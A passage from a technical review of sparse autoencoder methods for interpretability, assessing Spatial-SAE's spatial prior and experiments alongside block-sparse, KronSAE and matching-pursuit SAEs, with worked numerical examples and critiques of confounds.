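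The sums of differences run over pairs of neighbouring patches. The constant κ is just large enough to keep the part for r from becoming negative, and μ sets the strength of the whole term.

On a grid where each patch has four neighbours, suppose a latent is 1 on a square of n × n patches away from the edge of the image and 0 elsewhere. The square has 4n pairs of neighbours with different values, so the smooth term inside the bracket adds a penalty of 4/n per active patch. That is 4 for a single patch and 1 for a 4 × 4 square. For an innovation latent, the penalty per patch instead increases with the size of the square. It is κ − 4/n, which on a 16 × 16 grid is about 3.9 for a single patch and 6.9 for the 4 × 4 square. A standard SAE loss would give the same penalty per patch in every case.

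The encoder changes too. It computes a patch's smooth code only from neighbouring patches, and its innovation code from what the smooth part doesn't reconstruct. The two codes use separate sections of the dictionary.

Mencattini and colleagues first tested this on artificial images with 256 known concepts. They made smooth concepts by blurring random noise and keeping its higher values, and local concepts by placing small round spots on the grid. They did not draw the data from their own prior because Spatial-SAE approximates the most probable code under that prior, so beating a standard SAE on data drawn from it would be unsurprising. The table gives the share of 300 matched runs that Spatial-SAE won for each type of SAE.

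| SAE type | Match to true directions | Accuracy of firing (F1) | Less mixing of concepts | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 87.7% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

Win rates don't show how large the differences are, and the artificial data are still close to the method's assumptions. Every image consists of a smooth part plus a local part, as the method assumes. Within each spot, the generator also switches off every other patch in a chessboard pattern. Neighbouring patches in a spot are therefore never both active, which is the kind of pattern the innovation term favours.

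A bigger problem is that Spatial-SAE received the true smooth and local parts of each activation as separate inputs in these experiments, while the standard SAE received only their sum. To measure the effect of this advantage, Mencattini and colleagues trained a TopK version with the separate inputs but no spatial term (μ = 0) in 159 settings. This version beat the standard TopK SAE in 98% to 99% of settings, depending on the measure. Adding the spatial term improved results further in 91% to 96% of settings at the lowest strength they tried, 80% to 85% at the middle one and 64% to 79% at the highest. The largest F1 gain from adding the term was 6.9 percentage points. The spatial prior therefore helps on these data, but most of Spatial-SAE's near-perfect win rate doesn't depend on it.

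Real images are a harder test because the encoder has to infer the two parts. Mencattini and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on activations from the vision model DINOv2 for photographs in which people had outlined objects and regions. For each class of object, they found the latent that detected it best and divided that latent's F1 by the F1 of a probe trained with labels. For TopK, this normalised F1 rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. Their measure of region coherence, which compares codes within and across outlines at equal distances, rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Both measures also improved for the other three types of SAE, as did ratings of the latents by a language model that was not told which method had produced them.

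Reconstruction was worse than with the standard SAE, mostly in fine detail. The standard SAE's share of variance explained was higher by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change fastest. Mencattini and colleagues argue that this loss is acceptable because a dictionary with mixed concepts can reconstruct better than one with clean concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this with SAEs that were too sparse. But one could excuse any loss in reconstruction this way, and fine detail may include small objects that matter.

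Part of the gain may also come from filling holes in the maps of where latents fire, without changing what the latents represent. Suppose an object covers 100 patches and a latent fires on 60 of them and nowhere else, giving an F1 of 0.75. If smoothing the map extends the latent to 95 of the object's patches and 10 outside it, F1 rises to 0.93, even though the latent's direction is the same. Smoothing the maps of a trained standard SAE would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect. The smooth encoder also reads neighbouring patches, so comparing it with a standard SAE can't by itself separate the effect of the prior from that of the extra input.

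### Dependence within a single code

The methods discussed so far link the codes of different inputs. Other methods change how latents within one code relate to each other, and these concern claims A and C.

The block-sparse featurizers of Fel, Jacobs and colleagues activate latents in groups instead of selecting them one at a time. A block can represent a concept with several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays, by using its latents as coordinates. Fel and colleagues found that these codes have shorter descriptions than SAE codes.

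The saving comes from identifying which latents are active. Naming 64 active latents out of 16,384 takes 600 bits if every set is equally likely. If the latents come in 4,096 blocks of four, a code with 16 active blocks also has 64 active latents, but naming the blocks takes only log₂(4,096 choose 16), or 148 bits. With 7 bits for the strength of each active latent, the total falls from 1,048 bits to 596.

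The saving depends on the blocks matching the data. If only half of each block is useful on a given input, the code needs 32 active blocks to supply the same 64 latents. Identifying those blocks takes 266 bits and encoding their 128 strengths takes 896, for a total of 1,162 bits, which is more than the SAE needs. The count also leaves out any savings from regularities in the SAE's own active sets. A shorter description is therefore good evidence that grouping suits the activations, but it may exaggerate the advantage over an SAE.

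KronSAE, by Kurochkin and colleagues, builds dependence into the encoder to save computation. It divides latents into groups and makes each latent from a pair of components, one from each of two sets. Two sets of four components can produce 16 latents. A latent fires only if both its components are active. If the latents made from components (1, 1) and (2, 2) both fire, all four components are active, so those made from (1, 2) and (2, 1) must also fire, unless a limit on the number of active latents removes them. Artificial data with groups of correlated features favour this design, particularly if the groups resemble its own. Success on such data would show that shared components can capture built-in correlations, but a language model's features may not fall into groups of this form.

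*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) proposes matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time instead of scoring them all at once as a standard encoder does. The encoder picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder, so each choice depends on the previous ones.

This helps when feature directions overlap, so that one strong feature could also activate another feature's latent. If only the first feature is present, matching pursuit picks its latent and subtracts its contribution, which leaves no residual to activate the second latent. The strengths can still be wrong when both features are present. Suppose their unit-length directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and their strengths are 3 and 1. The first latent takes a value of 3.6 because it also captures the part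 of the second feature that lies along its direction. After that part is subtracted, the second latent takes a value of only 0.64.

The search is also slower. With 64 active latents, the encoder has to go through the dictionary 64 times unless it stores the similarities between all pairs of latents. Mencattini and colleagues point out that the method still treats patches as independent of each other.

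Choosing latents in sequence doesn't remove the incentive for absorption either. Suppose a general and a specific feature have orthogonal directions and are both present with strength 1. If the dictionary contains a latent that points halfway between them, it scores 1.41, while the two correct latents each score 1. Matching pursuit picks the merged latent first. That latent reconstructs the whole input, so the other two are never picked.
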